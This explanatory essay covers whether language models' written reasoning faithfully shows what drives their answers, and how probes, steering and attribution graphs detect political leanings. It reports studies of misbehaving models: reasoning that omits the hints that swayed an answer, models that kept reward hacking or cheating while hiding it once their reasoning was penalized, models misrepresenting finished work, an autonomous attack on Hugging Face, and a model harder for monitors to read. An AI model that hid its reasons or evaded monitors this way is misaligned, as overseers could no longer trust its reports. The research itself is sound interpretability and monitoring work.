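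A model produces tokens in order, so its written reasons can influence its answer only if they come first. When a response opens with a verdict and then argues for it, the argument cannot have produced the verdict, though the same internal activity may have produced both. Even when the model reasons before answering, users may not see all of that reasoning, because some companies display only a summary.

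Let x stand for the prompt, r for the written reasoning and a for the answer. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning texts that the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

The prompt affects the reasoning a model writes, and it is still part of the input when the model chooses its answer. A cue in the prompt, such as the office the user holds, could therefore slant the reasoning or change the answer directly. In either case, the reasoning might not mention the cue. Researchers can test for these effects by changing the prompt and reading the reasoning, or by keeping the prompt and changing the reasoning.

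### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, multiple-choice questions with hints that should not affect the answer. In one version, the user remarked that a particular option was probably right. In another, the prompt contained worked examples whose correct option was always "A". The models were told to reason step by step before answering. When the hints pointed to wrong options, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

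Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar test on two that did, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put each question to the model with and without a hint. One hint was a professor's opinion, for example, and another was an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They kept the cases in which the model moved from some other option to the hinted one, and measured:

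mention rate = switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions using the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Some of those switches would have happened without the hint, because answers vary between runs, and the researchers corrected for this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned it less often on a harder set of questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation isn't necessarily complete.

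Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may have different rates. But the arithmetic shows why a low rate matters. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the user's office did or did not influence an answer. Suppose also that the model mentions such an influence 25% of the time when there is one, and never when there isn't. If the reasoning doesn't mention the user's office, the probability that it had an influence is still about 43%:

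(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

But a mention would settle the question. Written reasoning can therefore justify distrusting an answer much more easily than it can justify trusting it.

An explanation that omits an influence on the answer isn't always false. A person who hears a professor's opinion may look at the question again, find an argument for the option the professor favors and sincerely accept it. The argument then played a part in her answer, even though she wouldn't have found it without the professor. Something similar may happen in a model, and its explanation would then be incomplete but not invented. That could be enough for someone who only wants to assess the argument, but not for someone who wants to know whether the answer is impartial, because the omitted influence is what Na alleged when she complained of a biased question.

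### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning while keeping the question the same. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all ten, the other nine probably did little to determine it. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the model relies on its reasoning, the mistake should often change its answer.

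The results depended heavily on the task. On three of the eight tasks, each a set of school-level science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. Larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, plausibly because they could often reach the answer without it.

Two further tests examined why the reasoning helped in the cases where it did. The researchers replaced it with a row of dots, which gave the model as many tokens to compute with but no content, and accuracy did not improve. They also had a model reword the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. The benefit seems to have come from the ordinary meaning of the text, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording.

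For the Cabinet question, the cutting test would stop the model's reasoning before it cited any article of the Constitution. If the model still concluded that the objection was wrong, the articles would seem to have had no effect on its answer. But they could still have served as a real check, just as someone who guesses a sum can check it on paper and get the same number. A changed answer is ambiguous too, since a model may simply copy the last conclusion in the text without following the argument for it.

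A model can also pass the cutting test and fail the hint test. Suppose the user's office leads a model to write down only the arguments for attendance, and the verdict follows from them. Cutting those arguments would change the verdict, so they did influence it. But the written reasoning would still leave out that the model wrote only those arguments because of the user's office.

### Changing something the reasoning leaves out

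Another test changes a fact that the reasoning doesn't treat as relevant. Turpin and colleagues wrote ambiguous stories about two people from different social groups, with a weak clue about the behavior of each. They asked models which person had done something bad, then swapped the clues and asked again. If the clues determined the answer, it should have changed. Often it didn't, and the models tended to pick the person who fit a stereotype. In their explanations, the models cited the clues, treating the same behavior as important in one version and unimportant in the other, and did not mention the stereotype.

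This result is closer to a constitutional dispute than the hints are. A lawyer reading one of those explanations would see evidence and an inference from it. The lawyer would notice the problem only by comparing it with the explanation of the swapped version, where the same evidence has a different weight. A model could give weight to 25 years of practice when one party is in government and dismiss it as habit when the other is, and each opinion would look reasonable by itself.

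Models also do this without anyone planting a bias. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger, longer or later than another, and separately asked the reverse. Sometimes a model answered yes to both questions and wrote a coherent argument each time. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had leaned towards "yes" first and found the argument afterwards. They found this pattern in 13% of question pairs for the small model GPT-4o mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning.

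That trend is encouraging, but these questions have definite answers, so a better model can avoid the contradiction just by knowing the facts. Knowledge helps less on contested questions. The opposite opinions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected contained no unsound legal analysis, and knowing more law would not necessarily have kept the models from writing either of them.

### Tasks that need written steps

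The tests so far used many questions that a model can answer without writing anything down, but some tasks are too hard for that. A model's layers run one after another, so a model with 80 layers can perform at most 80 stages of calculation in sequence before it has to pick a token. Multiplying two very long numbers may take more. If the model writes an intermediate result, that result becomes input to the first layer, and the calculation can continue from there. With n written tokens, the limit rises to about 80 × n stages. When a task needs more than 80 stages, part of the computation must therefore pass through the written text.

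Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind distinguish reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that computes it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, they used tasks too difficult to solve without written steps and tested whether models could keep a hidden purpose out of the text. The models succeeded only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the system that read their reasoning. The researchers think the earlier failures mostly involve rationalization and don't show that written reasoning is useless in general.

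Investigators have found models' written reasoning useful in practice. In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, 2026). Written reasoning should be most informative in long operations like this one, where many steps depend on earlier ones.

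The range of tasks for which models need written reasoning may be shrinking, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and a commentary on the release, *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade its monitors, so they are better evidence of what it can do than of what it usually does.

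Part of Astra uses recurrent depth, which means that activations pass through some of the same layers repeatedly. This adds steps of calculation without adding text. Kahn reports that some of the model's reasoning therefore never appears in words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his colleagues replied that they had limited the technique so that the reasoning would stay legible. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

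### Whether a constitutional question needs them

A model can give a constitutional verdict immediately, in a single word, but that verdict may not be as good as one reached through written reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, compared the two ways of answering for 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Writing out the steps helped mainly with mathematics and formal logic. On a broad test of academic subjects, it made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Models that reason in writing also had no clear advantage in Gubelmann and Hongler's constitutional tests.

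A model may still need written steps for parts of a constitutional question. It might have to follow a cross-reference from the Government Organization Act to the Cabinet's own rules, check which officials each provision covers, and work out whether a later amendment changed the list. It could well do this work in its written reasoning. But weighing the president's power of supervision against an investigator's independence has no known sequence of steps that the model must complete before reaching a verdict. An opinion could therefore show faithfully how the model read the provisions without showing why it decided as it did.

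Reasoning can change a model's verdict even if the model doesn't need it to reach one. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, using the question of whether to support affordable housing near one's home. They told three openly available models to answer as survey respondents with a given party and housing situation. Each model answered 90 matched sets of questions in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief rationale, and a rationale followed by a choice. The researchers compared four answers from each set, on supporting and voting for a project an eighth of a mile away or two miles away, which made 360 comparisons per model for each format with a rationale.

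| Model | Answers that differed from the plain choice when the choice came before the rationale | Answers that differed when the rationale came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column is a useful baseline because a rationale written after a choice cannot have changed it. The differences in that column must come from chance, from the request for a rationale, or from rationales the model had already written for earlier items in the same questionnaire. For Qwen and Gemma the baseline is small and putting the rationale first had a large effect, but most of Phi's changes might have happened anyway.

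Writing the rationale first did not shift the models' answers in one consistent direction. On a four-point scale, average support fell by 0.16 for Qwen and 0.36 for Gemma when the rationale came first. Phi's average hardly moved, because 15.3% of its answers became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive. All three models mentioned distance more often when the rationale came first, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Cai and colleagues did not test whether writing about distance made the models more reluctant to support a nearby project. They would have had to change the mentions of distance and check whether the choices changed too.

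The experiment used fairly small models playing ordinary residents, so the percentages may not carry over to Gemini answering a constitutional question. It is still evidence that reasons written before an answer can affect it, and evidence against treating those reasons as an explanation of the answer the model would have given without them. If a politician gets a one-word verdict and then asks for a reasoned opinion in a new conversation, the opinion may reach the opposite verdict. Even if it agrees, it describes a second process, and the first may have worked differently.

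### Training on the written reasoning

Developers can change what a model writes about its reasons without making the same change to what it does. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, gives an example, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). It involves reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. Google analyzed a small training run in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning, so training put direct pressure on that reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

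Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts there were, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in the first run.

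Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalized a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, and under strong pressure it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Rewarding only a model's answers doesn't guarantee that it will disclose what influenced them either. Chen and colleagues trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded them for giving that answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of six setups their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

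Nobody ran these experiments on political answers, but developers have an obvious motive to try something similar. A company that wants its model to look neutral might penalize reasoning that mentions the user's party or calls an argument conservative. The model would probably mention these things less often, but the user's party could still influence its answers. Readers would then have less reason to rely on the written reasoning, even though it looked cleaner. It would be safer to train the model on whether its answers change with the user's party, as Gaebler and colleagues did with sycophancy, without rewarding or penalizing the written reasoning.

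Cheng also reports that Gemini models tend to have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that as of October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than any other current model. A model with this control can shape its reasoning to suit an instruction, which makes it less likely that the text has to reflect how the model reached its answer. This does not show that Gemini used that control in the answers that Korean politicians posted.

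### Asking a model about its motives

A user who doubts the written reasons can ask the model whether it was trying to please him. But its training data included a lot of text about bias in chatbots, so it could write a sensible reply without any information about how it produced this particular answer. Researchers therefore look for reports about itself that a model could not have produced from general knowledge.

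Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) made this requirement precise in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. If a model has access to its own internal states, its reports about itself should predict its behavior better than a very similar model's reports do. They asked 21 open models whether sentences were grammatical and which word was likely to come next, then compared the replies with the probabilities each model assigned. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's replies did, so the apparent self-knowledge was knowledge of English that the models shared.

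Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) got a more hopeful result with a design closer to the weighing of considerations in a legal opinion. In *Self-Interpretability*, they trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between things like apartments, loans and vacations. Each kind of choice had its own randomly generated weights for the attributes involved, so natural light might count for much more than quiet surroundings. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each attribute mattered to them, the reports tracked the weights the models were using. Further training on accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate, including for choices outside that training.

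Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what people usually want in an apartment. They may have stored the preference in a form they could both act on and describe. That is a kind of self-knowledge, and it would be very useful in legal reasoning to know, for example, that a model gave settled practice twice the weight of the president's supervisory power. But legal considerations don't come in a short list with numbers attached, as an apartment's attributes do. Something the model has never learned to describe as a consideration, such as the user's tone, may also influence its verdict.

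Other experiments test whether a model notices changes to its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them while the model was in an unrelated conversation, and asked it whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. The model can therefore detect some changes to its activations, but not reliably, so its failure to report an influence is again weak evidence that there was none.

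Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the activations for "bread" to the part of the conversation before the word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a reason for it. The model's report evidently drew on its earlier activations and not just on the text, as genuine introspection would, but the reason it gave was false because Lindsey had inserted the word.

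A model may also have no motive that it could report. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, looked at cases where models misrepresented the work they had done. The written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, only something like a note that it was time to summarize. It is unclear whether the model intended to deceive or was following a habit that produces misleading summaries. A model could likewise favor its user out of a habit of agreeable phrasing, and truthfully report that it had no plan to do so.

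Plunkett and colleagues could check their models' reports because they had set the weights themselves, and Lindsey could because he had chosen and added the concept. Nobody set the weights behind the verdict in Lee's post, so if Gemini reported that it had relied on the statute and ignored who was asking, researchers would need controlled changes to the prompt or evidence from the model's activations to check that report.

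## What internal activity shows about political leanings

Activations can provide such a check only if researchers can tell which of them relate to politics. Several teams have looked for political leanings in open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and have generally found them. But a model may represent a leaning that didn't affect a given answer, and even an effect on the answer wouldn't establish that the model holds a political view. A model has to represent both parties' positions to summarize a debate between them fairly, for example.

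### Finding a political direction

The usual method starts with two sets of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Researchers run each statement through the model and record its activations at one layer, often only the list of numbers for the last token, which can take in information from all the earlier ones. Call this list h. In a model with eight billion parameters it may contain about 4,000 numbers, so h is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The simplest concept direction is the difference between two averages:

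d = average h on left-leaning statements − average h on right-leaning statements

Researchers score a new statement by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in d and adding up the products. This sum is written h · d, and a higher score means the statement is further left.

Two dimensions are enough to show how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose that heated wording raises both numbers in h, while left-leaning content raises only the first:

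| Statement | h | Score on d = (2, 0) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated, left-leaning | (6, 4) | 12 | 1 |
| Calm, left-leaning | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Heated, right-leaning | (4, 4) | 8 | −1 |
| Calm, right-leaning | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 |

The left-leaning statements average (4, 2) and the right-leaning ones average (2, 2), so the difference d is (2, 0). Left-leaning statements should therefore score higher, but the heated right-leaning statement scores 8 and the calm left-leaning one scores only 4.

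A probe can correct for this. A logistic probe has a weight for each number in h, together written w, and a constant b:

P(left-leaning | h) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. In the example, w = (1, −1) and b = −1 give the scores in the last column, which correspond to probabilities of about 73% and 27%. The negative weight on the second number cancels the effect of heated wording.

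Steering uses a direction to change the model's activations while it is running:

h′ = h + αd

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. With α = 1, the heated right-leaning statement moves from (4, 4) to (6, 4), where the heated left-leaning one was. The later layers then compute with the altered numbers.

Averages and probes can differ this much in real models too. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, recorded the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Tam scored each method by the chance that it places a randomly chosen Republican tweet further right than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the difference of averages in the example above scores 0.75, because it gets three of the four pairs right. At layer 18 of 32, the difference of averages scored 0.715. A trained probe scored 0.945,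 or 0.935 on tweets kept out of its training. Tam infers that partisanship takes up more than one dimension in the model. It may, but the example above shows that something unrelated to politics, such as heated wording, can produce the same kind of gap.

### Leanings in open models

Much of this work builds on *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025). The researchers prompted three models of about seven billion parameters to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They recorded the output of every attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. They then trained a probe on each head to predict the politician's position on a liberal-to-conservative scale that political scientists calculate from roll-call votes. For politicians left out of its training, the best probe in each model produced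 a ranking that had a correlation of about 0.85 with the correct order, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers shuffled the politicians' scores, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

A model might have memorized published scores for well-known politicians, so Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts asking for a statement from each of 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated 0.72 to 0.80 with human analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant. This is good evidence that the models' representation covers more than congressional voting records, although the models may also have learned the outlets' reputations.

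A single left-right direction can conflate different issues. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write about 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements based on news headlines. They sorted the statements into economic (equality or market), diplomatic (globe or nation), civil (liberty or authority) and social (progress or tradition) categories. They tested eight open models with one to eight billion parameters. At its best layers, the logistic probe classified 92% to 96% of new statements correctly, depending on the model, compared with 64% to 92% for the difference of averages.

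In a plot of one Llama model's activations, the right-leaning "market" statements were mixed in with the left-leaning "liberty" ones. At layer 8 of the same model, the direction for economic equality (left) correlated 0.85 with the direction for civil authority (right), but by layer 28 the correlation had dropped to −0.17. A probe trained only on "left" and "right" did well on statements like those it had seen but worse on outside questionnaires, where the separate probes remained accurate. The questionnaires matter because GPT-4o wrote the training statements, so a probe could do well on similar ones by learning how GPT-4o imitates each side.

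Some researchers break a direction down into smaller parts. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned patterns, called features:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

In Tam's case, n was 32,768, and at most 64 of the amounts a could be nonzero for any one tweet. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. Attribution graphs, which trace how one part of a computation influenced another, often use features of this kind.

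Of the ten features most useful for predicting which party a tweet came from, five had recognizable political content. One responded to talk of voting rights and threats to democracy, and its 30 most activating tweets all came from Democrats. Another responded to angry conflict, and its top 30 tweets split 16 to 14 between the parties. The label "voting rights" comes closer to naming a consideration than "left" does. But the parties also tweet about different subjects, so a feature can predict a tweet's party from its topic even if it doesn't represent what the tweet argues.

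Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained left- and right-leaning versions of four models on six topics. They then looked for neurons, the small units inside a layer, whose activations differed most between the versions. About 4.35% of neurons differed strongly on every topic, and another 0.65% on particular topics. When the researchers copied the activations of the first group from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved right on all the topics. Copying the activations of neurons specific to one topic mostly moved answers on that topic. However, this method finds neurons that change when a model is trained to lean left or right, and the original model's answers may depend on other neurons.

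Political arguments also rest on broader ideas of what authority is for. Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, studied two frames for these ideas, one that likens government to a strict father and one that likens it to a nurturing parent. They found single dimensions in the activations that correlated strongly with each frame. They used only 39 texts for each frame and 39 for comparison, and they describe the work as exploratory. The frames also overlap, since a father who checks his child's homework fits both.

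### Representing a leaning without using it

Kim and colleagues ran one of their probes on essays as Mistral 7B wrote them. In an essay that gave both sides of the immigration debate, the reading was liberal while the model listed the benefits of immigration and conservative while it listed the problems. A fair summary should produce readings like these, because the model has to track which side it is presenting. Likewise, a strong partisan reading midway through an answer about the Korean Cabinet could mean only that the model was describing the opposition's objection.

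Even an extremely accurate probe does not show that the model uses what the probe detects. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on American politicians, then gave the models their names with a different task, to reverse the letters. A politician's ideology has no bearing on how to spell her name backwards, but probes could still read it fairly well:

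| Model | Generate a statement by an American politician | Reverse the letters of an American politician's name | Generate a statement by a member of the European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.771 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.881 | 0.682 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.458 |

The figures are correlations between the best probe's predictions and scores based on votes. The models' activations probably encoded the political associations of a familiar name whether or not the task needed them. The researcher supplies the labels and trains the probe to predict them from any information in the activations, and the rest of the model may not use that information. In the two-dimensional example, the probe would classify all four statements correctly even if no later layer used the first number.

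The same problem affects attempts to read how a model weighs considerations, which would be more useful for a constitutional question than reading whether it leans left or right. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models answer moral questions in four written steps. For each step, another model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as 40 to Kant's ethics of duty and 30 to utilitarianism. In two open models of about 70 billion parameters, probes predicted this division from the activations with errors 17% to 22% smaller than those of a baseline that used only the step number.

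But the researchers took the activations from the end of each step, after the model had written it, and the labels came from the same text. The probes may therefore have been detecting what the model had just written. If the model's written reasons were unfaithful, a probe could still match them accurately. A probe for "precedent" or "constitutional text" would have the same weakness if its labels came from the model's written opinion.

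### Testing whether a leaning affects an answer

Steering is better evidence of influence than a probe's accuracy. Kim and colleagues steered their three models while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. The strength and direction of the steering correlated with how conservative the essays sounded, at 0.38 to 0.61 depending on the model. GPT-4o rated the essays, after the researchers checked that its ratings closely matched those of a politically mixed group of people. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similarly simple method reliably shifted models' political answers in several languages.

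Almost any large enough push will alter what a model writes, so a change in the output could come from the size of the push rather than its direction. The standard control is a push of equal size in a random direction. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used this control on models that grade other models' answers. Pushing along the bias direction shifted the grades, while a random push had at most a tenth of the effect at every layer. The paper concludes that the direction is sufficient to change the grades, but doesn't claim that biased grades normally arise through it.

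The size of the push also matters. Tam's pushes were 15% to 30% of the size of the activation. A user who mentions his office may move the activation much less, and too little to change the answer. To show that a leaning affected one answer, a researcher would need to measure how far the prompt moved the activations along the direction, then remove that movement and see whether the answer changed. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals (2026)* applies steering to a similar question about credit decisions. It adds the average difference between the model's activations for Black and white applicants and counts how many decisions flip, to test whether the model's information about race affects its decisions.

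Researchers can also remove a direction. If u is the direction scaled to a length of one, the formula is:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

In a case like Lee's, a researcher could remove a partisan direction from the model and see whether the answer changed. If it did, and removing a random direction left the answer the same, that would be good evidence that partisanship had contributed to it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because an answer can still be partisan after one partisan direction is removed. When Tam removed the partisan direction, Llama completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a bland biography, but it still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative complaint about government dictating treatment. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread across the model's parameters or take up several dimensions, or that later layers may restore it.

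Tam describes the effects of steering on 150 prompts as systematic and predictable, and some of the examples fit that description. Llama called Medicare for All more equitable when steered to the left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered to the right, in a quotation it attributed to a Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for such quotations.

In the constitutional example, however, pushing the model in either direction produced text that ran against the parties' usual positions. Tam gave Llama the opening "Packing the Supreme Court would be". Packing means adding justices, which Democrats have supported more than Republicans in recent years. When the model was pushed left, its output called packing a "grave threat" to democracy and attributed the phrase to Barack Obama. When it was pushed right, the output called packing a power grab by Trump, then argued that the Constitution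 doesn't fix the number of justices and that a law setting it at 13 would be constitutional. On Obamacare, pushes in both directions produced arguments against repeal. The direction may control partisan names and vocabulary more reliably than conclusions, which would limit its use for explaining a constitutional verdict.

How well probes read a concept does not predict how well steering with it works. In Huang and colleagues' larger experiment, the probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in a Llama model and layer 17 of 81 in a Qwen model. A rough estimate put the layers most responsive to steering at 6 and 1, respectively. When the researchers steered the models during text generation, Qwen's accuracy advantage from keeping to one ethical theory grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points, while Llama's fell from 1.3 points to slightly below zero. Only the steered models were compressed, so steering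 may not account for all of the change. A direction's effect can also vary with the task. Nourji reports that Tianyi Zhang's *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a liberal-conservative direction carried over to detecting bias but not to simulating how people vote.

### Whether the model holds the view

Without steering, all three of Kim and colleagues' models wrote essays that raters placed on the liberal side of the midpoint. "Liberal" is a fair description of that output, but the same models will write as a conservative senator when asked, and their activations change accordingly. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared how models represent 10,000 common English words after being told to adopt a liberal or a conservative perspective, and found that the instruction reorganizes the representations. A person who impersonates a political opponent still has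 her own opinion while she does it. To show something similar in a model, researchers would have to find a leaning that persists across personas and wordings and that guides answers when nobody has asked for a viewpoint.

Hu and colleagues come closest to claiming that a model hides an opinion. They read off the words that each layer of Mistral 7B favored as the model processed a statement about taxing the rich to provide for the poor. After the researchers pushed the model to the political right, the middle layers favored "negative", but the last two favored "subject", which would begin a reply that the question is subjective. They conclude that a model's expressed opinions are not necessarily its internal intentions. The experiment shows that late layers can override what earlier layers favor, but it is weak evidence that the model was concealing a view of its own, because the researchers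 had introduced the conservative leaning themselves.

Models also contain much information about other people's opinions. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) gave seven models descriptions of voters, with details such as age, education and views on immigration. They found components that promote the names of particular parties, and used the activity of these components to predict how such people vote in six countries. In many cases these predictions were closer to election surveys than predictions from the models' own answers. Strengthening the components made party names more likely, even when the question was which ice cream someone would order, while a random change of the same size had no significant effect. Ball and colleagues still say their findings do not imply that models hold preferences or beliefs, since the activations reflect associations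 between kinds of people and parties in the training data.

Assessing Na's complaint about Lee's question does not require deciding whether Gemini has political opinions. If the president's apparent wishes swayed the verdict, the answer was not impartial, even if the model has no views. A model with views might also set them aside, as people expect judges to do. The first premise of the argument for trust depends mainly on what influenced the answer, and most studies of political content in activations were not designed to determine that for any single reply.

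### Choosing what counts as left and right

Someone has to label the examples used to train a probe, and the labels contain political judgments. Hu and colleagues put liberty on the left and authority on the right, and include guns among the topics in that group. But in American arguments about guns, it is usually conservatives who appeal to liberty. Hu and colleagues give their own example from France, where people commonly call the National Front far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies.

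Kim and colleagues' scale comes from votes in Congress, where two parties divide fairly neatly along one line. They warn that a single line may represent ideology less well in less polarized countries. Nourji's results for the European Parliament, in the last column of the table above, support the warning. The scores came from the votes of 695 members from 15 countries between 1999 and 2004, and the probes predicted them much less well than American scores. Probes for American politicians from the same years reached 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data was not the main reason. The models may have seen less English text about the European members, or the left-right scale may fit those members worse. Their votes also divide along a second line, for and against European integration, which a left-right probe would miss.

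The Korean dispute about Cabinet meetings does not fit the American scale well either, because a party's view of presidential supervision may depend on whether it holds office. A researcher could train a new probe on Korean statements for and against attendance. But if nearly everyone who cites the president's power of supervision under Article 11 also supports the government, the labels cannot separate the legal argument from partisan loyalty. The probe would respond to both, and removing its direction would remove the legal argument from the model's reasoning along with the bias. To separate them, the researcher would need examples where one appears without the other, such as statements by government supporters who oppose attendance, or similar disputes from years when the other party held the presidency.

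## Tracing how an answer was computed, and where tracing stops

Probes and steering test for a concept a researcher has already picked. An attribution graph traces one token of an answer back through features that contributed to it, including ones nobody thought to look for. This is much closer to the evidence the argument for trust requires, since its first premise is about the considerations behind a single answer.

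### Building an attribution graph

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes it at each token. The neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces these blocks with substitutes that are easier to interpret.

The substitute is a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. The largest one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the neuron blocks' output at that layer and every later one:

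substitute output at layer ℓ = Σᵢ (activation of feature i × what feature i writes to layer ℓ)

Training rewards the substitute for matching the original blocks and penalizes it for using many features at once. Without that penalty, too many features would be active for people to interpret.

The substitute is not accurate enough to replace the model on its own. In a test on a small 18-layer model, with the easiest tokens left out, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's only 50% of the time. The researchers therefore repair the substitute separately for each prompt by copying the original's attention patterns and adding "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to correct whatever it got wrong. The repaired version produces exactly the original's output on that prompt, but the repair guarantees this match, so the match isn't evidence that the features explain the output.

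With attention held fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Here is how that might look, with invented numbers, for a feature that promotes a verdict in favor of attendance at Cabinet:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential supervision | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 59% |
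| Independence of investigators | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Error node | | | +0.1 | 6% |

The contributions add up to 0.5. To compute shares, the researchers divide each contribution's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values, here 1.7. They then multiply shares along each path to find indirect influence. If the user's phrasing supplies 40% of the input to the supervision feature, it accounts for about 24% of the influence on the verdict feature by that path (0.4 × 0.59). The shares measure how much a feature mattered but not which side it favored, so studying how a model weighed two considerations requires the signed contributions.

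Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. The researchers prune it by removing the nodes and links that influence the output least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. They then label the remaining features and group those that play similar roles.

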